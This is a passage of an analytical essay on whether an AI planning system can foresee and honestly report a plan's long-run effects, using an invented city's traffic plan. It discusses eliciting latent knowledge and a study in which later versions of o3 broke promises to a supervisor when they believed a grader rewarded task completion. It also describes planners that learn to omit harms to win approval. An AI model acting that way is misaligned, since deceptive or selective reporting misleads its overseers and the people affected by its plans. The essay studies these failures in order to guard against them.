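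A rule such as "fast growth soon ends" would have improved the measles forecasts and made the AI forecasts even worse. A planner can't tell from the shape of a curve whether such a rule applies. It needs to know what drives the growth and what might stop it, and Li and colleagues' models lacked this kind of causal knowledge.

Forecasters can also be wrong about a technology but right about its effects on society, or the other way round. Most of the forecasters Todd discusses correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. By contrast, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* largely came true, but most of those about politics and culture did not. The systemic effects of a plan have more in common with politics and culture than with scores on a mathematics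 test.

### Checking foresight without waiting for decades

Suppose the head of transport waits until 2036 to judge the planner. Traffic has grown by 10%, and the planner had said that the new signals would cause half of that growth. She still can't tell whether the planner was right, because she has no otherwise identical city without the signals to compare. In any case, she has to decide now, and the scores available to her come mostly from short-range questions.

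Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' results on ForecastBench's questions about statistics with their results in Freeciv. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. A good short-range record therefore predicted performance fairly well on somewhat similar tasks, but inconsistently beyond that. The reversal Merrill and colleagues found is a stronger reason for caution, because the better performers at short range did worse at long range.

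People already have to rely on long-range AI forecasts that nobody can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which four leading models forecast disasters as far ahead as 2100. The models gave a median probability of 6% that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual forecasts between 1.5% and 7.5%. Human experts asked a similar question said 2%. The institute argues for taking the models seriously partly because they match superforecasters on ForecastBench, but scores on that benchmark so far come mainly from much shorter-range questions.

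Human forecasters' short-range records have not settled such disagreements either. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists, 169 people in all, differed considerably as groups about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

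In a simulated world, researchers can see what happens both with and without a plan, and they don't have to wait for real events. They can also replay the same starting point many times to separate an effect from luck. But Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules and do not read forecasts about themselves. Real drivers do read such forecasts, and real shopkeepers invent new kinds of shop. A model given the rulebook could therefore do very well in the game and still fail in a city. A poor result in the game would not show that a model would fail in a city either, because models have been trained on far more text about cities than about Freeciv.

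Researchers could also train a model only on text written before some past date and have it forecast what came next. Ordinary models can't be tested fairly this way because their training data includes the outcomes. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that claimed superhuman results on questions with known answers. Live questions avoid this problem, but *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* notes that nobody can repeat those forecasts later under the same conditions.

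A model that had read nothing after 1982 could try to predict the elasticity that Duranton and Turner calculated from data for 1983 to 2003. Researchers could also ask a model that had read nothing after 1985 for treatments for Raynaud's and see whether it proposed fish oil. These tests would give decades of results at once, but researchers would have to keep out later editions and corrected dates that reveal what happened, and choose questions without favouring effects that are famous because they turned out to be real. Less text survives from earlier periods, so the model would probably be weaker than the planner whose foresight the city wants to judge.

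The city could also check early signs of the long-run effect. If the new signals add 10% to traffic steadily over ten years, they will add about 1% in the first year. If traffic normally varies by 2% from year to year, one city's count will be almost no help in detecting that increase. But if 50 cities chosen at random retimed their signals and 50 others waited, chance would typically shift the difference between the two groups by only about 0.4%, so a 1% effect would probably show. Choosing the cities at random would also rule out common causes of the retiming and the extra traffic. However, a first-year comparison would miss an effect on shops that begins only in the fifth year.

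Early signs become harder to interpret when people act on a warning. Suppose the planner warns that a street will probably decline, the council cuts rents there, and the street survives. Nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or whether it helped save the street. The planner could have forecast what would happen if the council did nothing, but *Hurdles* notes that such a forecast has no outcome to be scored against once the council acts. If the planner's developers record the warning as a failed forecast and train the next version to avoid such failures, the next version will give fewer warnings, including fewer useful ones.

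## Whether a planner that foresees an effect will report it

A planner that has learned to give fewer warnings may still foresee that a street will decline. According to the argument for foresight, disclosure is the only problem left once a planner can find the effects human analysts miss. Even if the planner in the invented city finds them, to inform the head of transport of an effect it must report what it expects (honesty), choose that effect over others when space is short (selection) and describe it in terms she understands (translation).

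### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem of honesty with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and it picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would still look good if a thief took the diamond and left a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond in place. To predict that video, the system must have worked out that the screen would be there, which the owner needs to know but can't learn from the video.

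The owner could ask the system whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers such questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter might become either a *direct translator*, which takes its answers from the system's own model of the world, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers and get the same score whenever people can judge correctly, so the training data doesn't distinguish them. Their answers differ when the thief has fooled everyone, which is when the owner most needs a correct answer.

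Mistakes in human labels make the problem worse. Suppose developers train the city's planner on 1,000 questions labelled by road appraisers, 50 of them about new traffic. The appraisers assume a fixed number of trips, as British appraisers did before 1994, so they label all 50 wrongly. If the planner's own beliefs are correct, a direct translator agrees with the appraisers 950 times and a human simulator agrees 1,000 times. Training then favours the human simulator, which would report that there will be no new traffic.

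Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both parts of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions will repeat them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, rewarding behaviour alone may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator, because the feedback favours neither.

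The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. It also doesn't rule out training methods that look at how a system reaches its answers. The first theorem assumes a perfect learner, which real systems are not. Christiano and colleagues expect that a method that already favoured the honest reporter could tolerate a few human errors.

Honest answers can still mislead. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable one. Suppose the planner expects exactly one of the three similar shopping streets to decline and considers each equally likely. For each street, the most probable answer is that it will not decline, with a probability of two-thirds. The planner could honestly give that answer three times and leave the impression that no street is at risk. To learn of the risk, the head of transport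 would have to ask for probabilities or ask about the three streets together.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to obtain a direct translator and then looked for a case that would defeat each one. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then trains the reporter on what really happened. This penalises a reporter whose answers match whatever the watchers believe. But the reporter could instead simulate a person who checks for every trick that people can think of. That reporter would do well in training and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

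In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in prizes. In one winning proposal, a thief raises the screen a little faster at each attempt, until it goes up unseen between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would describe the last two attempts in almost the same way, whereas a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. But the size of a change is hard to measure. If the system stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the stored text but greatly alters what it describes.

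At the end of 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved even in the worst case. He and his co-authors hoped for significant progress within a year. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues offered no solutions and called for others to propose them.

The counterexamples show what could go wrong in principle, but experiments have been more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. But these researchers had the right answers to compare with. If the city built a probe from its appraisers' judgements, the probe might find what the planner thinks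 appraisers believe rather than what it thinks is true.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach. The model is trained on judgements made under oversight of varying quality, and when used, it has to answer as an ideal evaluator would. This might work well where good evaluators notice things that poor ones miss, since the model can learn what improves as evaluators get better. It seems less promising for an effect that even the best evaluators in the training data overlooked.

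### Why slow effects are a hard case

Someone can open the vault and look for the diamond, but if the planner says that traffic will grow by 10% in ten years, the developers have to score that answer before anyone can check it. They therefore have to score it against what people currently believe, which is what a human simulator predicts.

Slow effects also undermine one of the cleverer proposals for the vault, which is to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the system's calculation. The system has to work out what happens in the room before it can predict the video, so an honest reporter needs only the early stages, while a human simulator needs the finished video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The system then works out what people will believe before it works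 out whether the theft happens, so the human simulator can answer at an earlier stage than the honest reporter. The decline of a shopping street could be similar, because it is easy to foresee that hardly anyone will blame the traffic signals and much harder to work out whether the signals will cause the decline.

Christiano and colleagues also limit their problem in a way that excludes many slow effects. They want true answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. "How many shops on these streets will be open in 2036?" is such a question. They do not require the system to volunteer effects that nobody knows how to ask about. In their example, a slight change in the composition of the air does people no obvious harm but gradually affects their minds. An outside observer might never notice, because by the time the harm is large, life has changed too much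 to compare with the past. They don't expect their method to reveal such effects and instead suggest caution, such as keeping people in conditions like those to which they are adapted. A complete solution to the vault problem could therefore still leave the head of transport unaware of an effect she had not thought of.

### What one model learned from its grader

The vault example shows what training could produce. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a related tendency in a real model. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a grader's scores. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

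The researchers asked whether the model did what users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict.

1. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
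3. In a coding test, both copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.
4. The researchers compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
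| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also gave the grader and other parties opposite preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so the results don't establish that a planner writing summaries would behave this way.

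One reason to worry about training a planner on approval is that the person who approves its summaries then acts as the grader. Suppose raters approve 90% of summaries that leave out the shop closures and 80% of those that mention them. A planner that seeks approval will learn to leave them out. Training will not penalize the omission, because the shops will not close until long after training has ended.

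The 9% figure is more encouraging, because the late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers could take old plans with known results and reward summaries that mention the unwelcome results. But graders can reward a planner only for reporting effects they recognise. A reward-seeking planner would learn to report those effects and would have no reason to report others. It would also pass the developers' tests, because it would write the same summaries as an honest planner whenever the graders could check them.

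The researchers' method could help developers test whether a planner reports the harms it foresees. They could train one copy of the planner to believe that graders like to read about harms and another to believe that graders don't, then have both summarise the same plan. If one copy listed many more harms, the other would probably be leaving out harms it foresaw.

### Twenty lines for 10,000 effects

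Even an honest planner has to choose which effects to report. If it foresees 10,000 and its report has room for 20, it can mention only one in 500. Moving the rest to an appendix would hardly help, because a person reading them at ten seconds each would need almost 28 hours.

It might seem sensible to leave out any effect too small for a person to care about. But suppose a plan for a large region costs a million people one minute a day each. This falls below any threshold per person that a planner is likely to use, yet the total is

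1,000,000 minutes / 60 ≈ 16,700 hours a day

which is more than the 10,000 hours a day that the invented city's plan claims to save. If the planner ranks effects by their totals instead, it may drop severe losses that fall on a few people. The table compares the lost minute with two other invented effects of the regional plan.

| Effect | Total time lost each day | Loss per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
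| A million people lose a minute | 16,700 hours | 1 minute |
| 2,000 bus passengers lose half an hour | 1,000 hours | 30 minutes |
| 40 wheelchair users lose an hour and a half | 60 hours | 90 minutes |

Ranking the effects by total time reverses the order produced by ranking them by loss per person. If the planner had room for only one, it would report either the effect on the million people or the effect on the 40, depending on which ranking it used.

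Transport economists have long disagreed about such small amounts of time. Riley (2010), in *Do small savings in travel time matter?*, argues that the size of a saving does not really matter. Critics reply that people may not notice small savings, or that ordinary variation in journey times cancels them out. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, wants a minimum threshold because it says five minutes saved on a commute is too little for work or a new hobby. It objects that US federal guidance counts savings as small as ten seconds. A five-minute threshold would remove the million lost minutes from the regional plan's accounts, but also the main benefit of the city's plan, which saves each commuter three minutes per journey.

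Thresholds have another drawback, as Allsop (2011) argues in *Discounting small time savings will favour big schemes*. With a five-minute threshold, one scheme that saves everyone ten minutes counts in full, while ten schemes that save a minute each count for nothing. Similarly, if ten plans each delay everyone by a minute a day, people lose ten minutes a day, and ten honest summaries may all leave this out.

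Better evidence would settle part of the dispute. Researchers usually estimate the value of small time savings from surveys in which people choose between imaginary journeys. *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel* (2013) discusses the shortcomings of this method and recommends reconsidering data on what travellers actually do. Such data could show how much a minute is worth to the person who loses it, but whether a million such losses matter more than an hour and a half for each of 40 wheelchair users is a question of values.

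The planner could try to learn the head of transport's values and apply them. But she may never have compared these losses before, and the residents may disagree with her. If the planner ranks effects by total time and she would have cared most about the wheelchair users, its summary will omit what she wanted to know, even if every line is true. Laws on what doctors and companies must disclose also have to distinguish what must be reported from what can be left out.

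Grouping effects saves space but loses detail. "Some travellers will face minor delays" covers both the million people and the bus passengers, but it is too vague to base any decision on. A dishonest planner seeking approval can also pick whichever defensible rule leaves out the most awkward effects, and a reader who sees only 20 lines can't tell that it did.

### Forecasts without short explanations

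Some effects are hard to describe briefly because the planner does not think about them the way people do. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes predictions about society using principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They think it is possible that language models already do some of their thinking in ways that "may not have short explanations".

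Suppose the planner predicts that the new signals will cause the city to lose 8% of its bus passengers. The forecast rests on 4,000 small regularities in things such as timetables, school hours and house moves. The three most important together account for only one of the eight percentage points. The planner can state its conclusion in one line but can't state its reasons. If it gives only the top three, the head of transport may find good answers to all of them and dismiss the forecast, even though it barely depends on them.

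More computing power does not necessarily help, because explaining a prediction can take more of it than making one. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein takes its shape. They think the second could well need much more computing power to train. A city that paid only for forecasts might therefore get a planner that cannot explain them.

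People can act on an unexplained forecast if the forecaster has a good record, as they do with hurricane forecasts from AI models. The bus forecast is harder to trust because the planner has no comparable record of forecasting ten years ahead.

Sometimes even the conclusion has no good equivalent in the reader's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "There was miasma" is roughly the right answer in the guests' language, but it could lead them to perfume the room instead of keeping away from one another. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorems by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

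### Checking and finding

Barak and Edelman point out that physics took generations to discover but takes only a few years to teach, which suggests that people could still supervise a stronger planner.

1. To find an effect, a planner has to search through an enormous number of possibilities.
2. Once it has found one, the reader has a single claim to examine.
3. Examining a claim takes much less ability than finding it.
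4. A person can therefore check the work of a planner far more capable than she is.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. The planner's forecast of new traffic is nearly as easy to check, because the head of transport can compare the planner's elasticity with Duranton and Turner's.

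The third step is much weaker for claims about the distant future, because following an argument is easier than finding out whether its conclusion is true. A reader can follow Swanson's reasoning about fish oil in a few minutes, but two decades later it was still unclear whether the treatment worked. A ten-year effect on shops takes at least ten years to observe, and the planner's explanation may sound just as convincing if it is wrong. Training on approval makes this worse because it rewards convincing explanations.

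The argument also fails for effects the summary leaves out. The planner can show the head of transport that 20 effects are real. To confirm that these are the 20 most important, she would have to compare them with the other 9,980, which is most of the work she wanted the planner to do. A claim that the plan has no other large effects is even harder to check, because she would have to repeat the search.

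### Is a problem of disclosure a smaller problem?

When somebody can name an effect, the city can ask the planner about it directly. If the planner has never modelled new traffic, no question will get a useful answer. If it has, the city can ask, "How much will driving grow by 2036, with and without the new signals?" Asking takes almost no effort, and the planner doesn't have to decide whether the subject is worth reporting, because the city has already chosen it. The answer also needs little translation. The city still has to rely on the planner's honesty, but it can repeat the question in different forms and look for contradictions.

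Better foresight can make it harder for a planner to disclose effects that nobody thinks to ask about. If a report has room for 20 effects, a planner that foresees 100 can report 20% of them, and one that foresees 10,000 can report 0.2%. The report may well include the most important effects, but only if the planner and the reader agree on what is important.

Dishonest omissions may also do more damage than the same number made out of ignorance. Suppose a plan has 12 harmful effects and eight beneficial ones of similar size. An analyst who misses half of each kind reports six harms and four benefits, so the summary is incomplete but has the right balance. A planner that foresees all 20 effects, and has learned that it gets less approval when it reports harms, might report all eight benefits and only six of the harms. Its summary is longer and every line is true, but it makes a harmful plan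 look beneficial. Human analysts slant their reports too, as probably happened in the appraisals with fixed trips. But they can deliberately omit only the harms they have noticed, while a planner that foresees every harm can omit whichever ones would have changed the decision.

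## What a plan summary can promise on each view

The head of transport can't check that a list of 20 effects is complete, so she could ask the planner to attach a promise to it. The value of that promise depends on whether it is about the future, what the planner knows, the probabilities the planner assigns, or what the city does after approval.

### Four promises

An *outcome promise* is about what will happen, such as "No large systemic harm will follow from this plan." Any large systemic harm breaks this promise, even if nobody could have foreseen it, so a careful and honest planner can still break it.

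A *knowledge promise* is about what the planner has worked out: "I have listed every effect that I foresee above this threshold." The planner breaks it by leaving out an effect it foresaw, even if that effect never happens, but not by failing to foresee a harm.

A *calibration promise* is a promise that events will happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, one in ten of the events called 10% likely will happen. No single event can break this promise, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

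A *procedural promise* is about what people will do after approval: "The city will monitor these indicators and will stop or reverse the plan if they reach these values." The planner can't make this promise alone, because the council has to agree to it. The council breaks it if nobody takes the measurements or if the plan continues past the agreed values.

Suppose the summary mentions no effect on shops, and the new signals cause one of the three streets to decline in year six. The planner has broken an outcome promise, but it has broken a knowledge promise only if it had modelled the decline. It hasn't broken a calibration promise, because it gave no probability. Whether anyone has broken a procedural promise depends on whether the city had agreed to count empty shops, and on what it did when the count reached the agreed number.

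| Promise | What breaks it | Who could notice | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | A large harm that the plan causes | Anyone who can measure the harm and rule out other causes | Often years later |
| Knowledge | A foreseen effect that is missing from the list | Someone who can inspect the planner's working | At approval in principle, perhaps never in practice |
| Calibration | Events that happen much more or less often than stated | Anyone who keeps a record of many forecasts | After dozens or hundreds of outcomes |
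| Procedure | Nobody measures, or the plan continues past the agreed values | Auditors and residents, if the city publishes the figures | Within weeks |

An outcome promise is hard to enforce even after ten years, because a harm counts against the plan only if it would not have happened anyway. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Suppose you helped an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Hájek argues that there is no true answer to whether the next coin somebody tossed would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, because it might have landed either way. If a street's fortunes depend on chance in the same way, there may be no fact about whether the northern street would have survived under the old signals. As one possible repair, Hájek considers comparing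 probabilities instead. The planner could promise that the signals will not raise the chance of decline by more than ten percentage points, which researchers could test across many cities.

A planner that never models the shops can keep a knowledge promise without listing any effects on them, because it foresees none. The promise therefore needs a description of the search, such as "I modelled traffic, buses, shops and housing for 20 years," and a threshold that catches both losses spread thinly across many people and losses concentrated on a few. The planner could list every effect with at least a 5% chance of taking 1,000 hours a day from residents in total, or an hour a day from any one resident. In the regional plan, this would catch both the million people who lose a minute and the 40 wheelchair users who lose an hour and a half. Checking that the planner has listed every such effect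 it foresees runs into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Checking calibration takes a lot of forecasts. Suppose a planner gives each of 20 unconnected events a 10% chance, so about two should happen. If the true chance is 20%, there is still a 21% chance that two or fewer will happen and the planner will look well calibrated. With 200 forecasts, an error this large would almost certainly be visible. One plan rarely has that many unconnected effects, so the city would have to pool the planner's forecasts for many plans. Even perfect calibration can be of little use. If exactly one of the three streets will decline, a planner that gives each a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated, but a shopkeeper can't tell from its forecasts whether her street is more at risk than the others. Calibration also doesn't measure what a planner leaves out, so a planner that omitted every harm could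 still have an excellent record.

### Which promises survive

| Promise | If foresight is good | If effects are unpredictable | If only average questions have answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Reasonable for most effects, with a margin of error | Not honest, unless the planner can keep steering events | Reasonable for total traffic, but not for a particular street |
| Knowledge | The planner can keep it, and the list covers most effects | The planner can keep it, but the list covers few effects | The list gives totals and groups at risk, such as "one of these three streets" |
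| Calibration | The planner can give probabilities near 0% or 100% | The planner can give only base rates | Precise forecasts for totals, base rates for streets |
| Procedure | A check on the forecasts | The main protection | Most useful for effects on particular streets |

On any of these views, an honest planner can keep a promise about what it knows, but that promise is much less useful when effects are unpredictable. "I have identified no other significant effects" is a promise of this kind, but a busy official could easily read it as a promise that no other significant effects will occur. That mistake matters little if the planner foresees nearly everything, but it is serious if the planner doesn't.

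The traffic plan seems to fit the last column best. The planner can promise that new traffic will cancel half to all of the time saved, because measurements from many cities support that range, but it can't promise that the northern street will be safe. A calibration promise can also fail if base rates shift unpredictably.

### What the law asks of people who make forecasts

Company directors and government agencies also have to decide which uncertain effects to report, and US law has rules for both.

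The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) concerned a company that publicly denied being in merger talks while the talks were going on. People who sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court had to decide whether talks that might still fail were "material", meaning important enough to matter to investors. It rejected a rule that talks become material only once the two companies agree on the price and structure of the deal, and held that the answer depends on both the probability of the merger and its significance to the company.

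A similar test would stop a planner from leaving out an effect merely because it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bus company will leave the city and strand 20,000 passengers, and a 90% chance that 500 drivers will lose a parking space. Multiplying probability by size gives an expected 1,000 passengers and 450 drivers, so the unlikely effect should come first in the summary. The Court asked for probability and size to be balanced, not multiplied, so the test also allows extra weight for severe losses.

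The test determines what is important, but it doesn't require a company to announce everything important. The company could have answered "no comment". Silence about the shops suggests there is nothing to find, while a planner that answered "no comment" would at least tell the head of transport where to look.

Since 1995, another rule, *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, has given companies a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. A written forecast qualifies if the company labels it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could change the result. It also qualifies if the person suing fails to prove that whoever made or approved it actually knew it was false or misleading. A company can therefore be badly wrong without being liable, because the law doesn't treat its forecast as a promise about the outcome.

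Because "or" joins these conditions, a company might be protected by its warnings even if it knows its forecast is false. Horwich (2010) examines this problem in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, and some courts have treated such knowledge as irrelevant if the warnings are good enough. Suppose the city's planner expects new traffic to cancel the whole gain within ten years, but it forecasts a lasting 27-minute commute and adds that "growth in demand could reduce the benefit". If the city copied the more lenient reading, the warning might excuse a forecast that the planner knew to be false. Arguably, though, a warning isn't meaningful if it presents an expected event as a mere possibility. A city could avoid the dispute by requiring both specific warnings and an honest forecast.

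The statute also withholds protection from forecasts about the business of a company that, within the previous three years, was convicted of certain crimes or came under certain orders for securities fraud. A city could similarly stop giving a planner the benefit of the doubt for some years after catching it withholding an effect. But the statute creates no duty to update a forecast. That would be a poor rule for a ten-year plan, because a planner could make an honest forecast in 2026, learn in 2028 that it was wrong, and have no duty to say so.

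A test based on what someone actually knew also rewards people for not looking. Environmental law instead holds agencies to what was *reasonably foreseeable*, so an agency can't excuse an omission by saying it never checked. This standard is harder to apply to a planner more capable than any human, because no official or judge knows what such a planner should have foreseen. The city might have to ask a second planner of similar ability, which could miss the same effects.

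Foreseeable effects can also continue indefinitely, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. Before approving it, the board had to report the project's significant environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act. In a report of more than 3,600 pages, the board noted that the railway could lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it didn't fully analyse either. An appeals court held that these effects were reasonably foreseeable and that the board should have examined them more thoroughly. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. All eight justices who took part agreed with the result, although three did not join the majority opinion.

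According to the majority, the effects of a separate project may be "factually foreseeable" without the agency having to study them. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project under review. Its study can include river pollution from the project that does damage miles away or years later, but it need not cover a housing development that someone might later build near a new highway. By analogy, the head of transport would read about new traffic on the ring road, but not about the suburb that developers build because the ring road is faster.

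The majority's practical argument was that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer reports, which delayed or stopped projects. Congress had already responded in 2023 by generally limiting the reports to 150 pages, while the railway's ran to 3,600. A city that demanded every foreseeable effect from its planner could also expect longer reports and delayed or abandoned projects.

Critics object that the Court borrowed limits from liability law, where they serve a different purpose. Before the decision, Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024) pointed out that an environmental report imposes no blame or damages, so it makes little sense to ask whether an agency deserves to be held responsible for an effect. After the decision, Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) drew the same distinction between making someone pay for a remote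 effect and making them describe it. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* adds that the owners of oil rights in Utah could surely have sued if the board had rejected the railway. Courts would then have accepted the link between the railway and the drilling that the majority found too weak for an environmental report.

The critics' distinction applies well to a plan summary. The head of transport does not control where developers build houses, but she can reject or change the signals, so a forecast of new houses is still useful to her. A capable planner also weakens the argument about delay, because it could model the suburb in an afternoon. But she would have no more time to read, so the city would still need a threshold.

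The majority also told judges to accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". This deference is easier to justify for a public agency with experts and published procedures than for a planner that may have learned to omit whatever its graders disliked.

### Does leaving out the unforeseeable mislead anyone?

The planner can't list an effect that nobody can foresee. If a summary doesn't mention such effects, readers may think they don't matter.

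The philosopher James Lenman raised a similar worry about ethics in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument step by step.

1. Many actions affect which people will come to exist, directly or through other actions.
2. Those people's lives have consequences of their own, and so on without any obvious end.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
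4. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know which action is right.

Lenman took this as a reason to reject consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an action is right. The traffic plan has consequences of this kind. New signal timings change when thousands of people get home, and a difference of even a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives.

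Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that we can't know which of two actions will turn out better over all of history. It doesn't help to assume that the unknown effects cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to gain or lose the city one hour, the total will typically be around 80 hours away from zero, in one direction or the other, and it tends to grow as the number of effects increases. But the effects do cancel in *expectation*, meaning on average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. For any one effect, the contribution to the choice is

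(probability if the city approves − probability if it rejects) × value of the effect

A child conceived after the new signals might become a tyrant, but so might a child conceived under the old ones. We have no reason to think either more likely, so the bracket is zero, however terrible a tyrant would be. Greaves calls such cases *simple* cluelessness. A summary that omits them doesn't mislead the head of transport, because they give her no reason to prefer the new signals or the old ones.

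Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you might give "red" a probability of one-half because the book is either red or not red, or one-tenth because there are ten colours on your list. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Some version seems right when we know nothing about a coin about to be tossed, and in the tyrant case every story about approval has an equally plausible counterpart about rejection.

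Other effects have no such counterpart. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. These arguments are of different kinds, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness. The effects don't cancel, even in expectation, because inconclusive arguments on both sides don't give us a reason to consider the two sides equally strong.

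In the invented city, the faster ring road might encourage people to build homes on the outskirts. That could lower rents for everyone, or it could draw customers and tax revenue away from the centre. Suppose the planner converts every effect into time and can only say that this one is worth between −8,000 and +8,000 hours a day, while the plan's other effects add up to a gain of 3,000. The total is then between −5,000 and +11,000. A summary that gives only the 3,000 is misleading, even though the planner doesn't know whether the missing effect is good or bad.

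The range also shows how much the decision depends on how one treats uncertainty. Greaves discusses representing this uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every estimate in the set, so the city is permitted to approve the plan or reject it. On a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any estimate, so neither choice is permitted. That makes the restrictive rule useless to an official who must choose. The planner can't settle which rule to use, but it can state the range and the main reasons on each side.

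*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) replies that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks. If so, a planner can't safely assume that the effects it leaves out are as likely to be good as bad. A planner that seeks approval could also abuse the distinction by calling an awkward effect unforeseeable and leaving it out. To guard against this, the city could ask for the best arguments that the effect would be good and that it would be bad. If the planner can give real arguments, the effect belongs in the summary.

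### Watching the plan and stopping it

A procedural promise seems to avoid these difficulties, because the city can react to an effect that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related case about AI policy in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the risks of AI are too hard to identify before people use it, so governments should prioritize resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. A procedural promise is attractive by that standard because it is useful whether the planner foresees a lot or very little.

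Narayanan and Kapoor suggest controlling AI systems with tools from other kinds of engineering, such as reversible actions, monitoring that alerts people when a system departs from its expected behaviour, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit. They also warn that people who must approve every decision may end up approving them without scrutiny. A city that monitors a plan after approving it depends less on what one official noticed during the review.

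Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Circuit breakers are close to an ideal case for a procedural promise, because the harm shows up at once and trading can resume soon after a halt. Systemic effects often take longer to appear, and the activity that causes them often can't restart soon after it is stopped.

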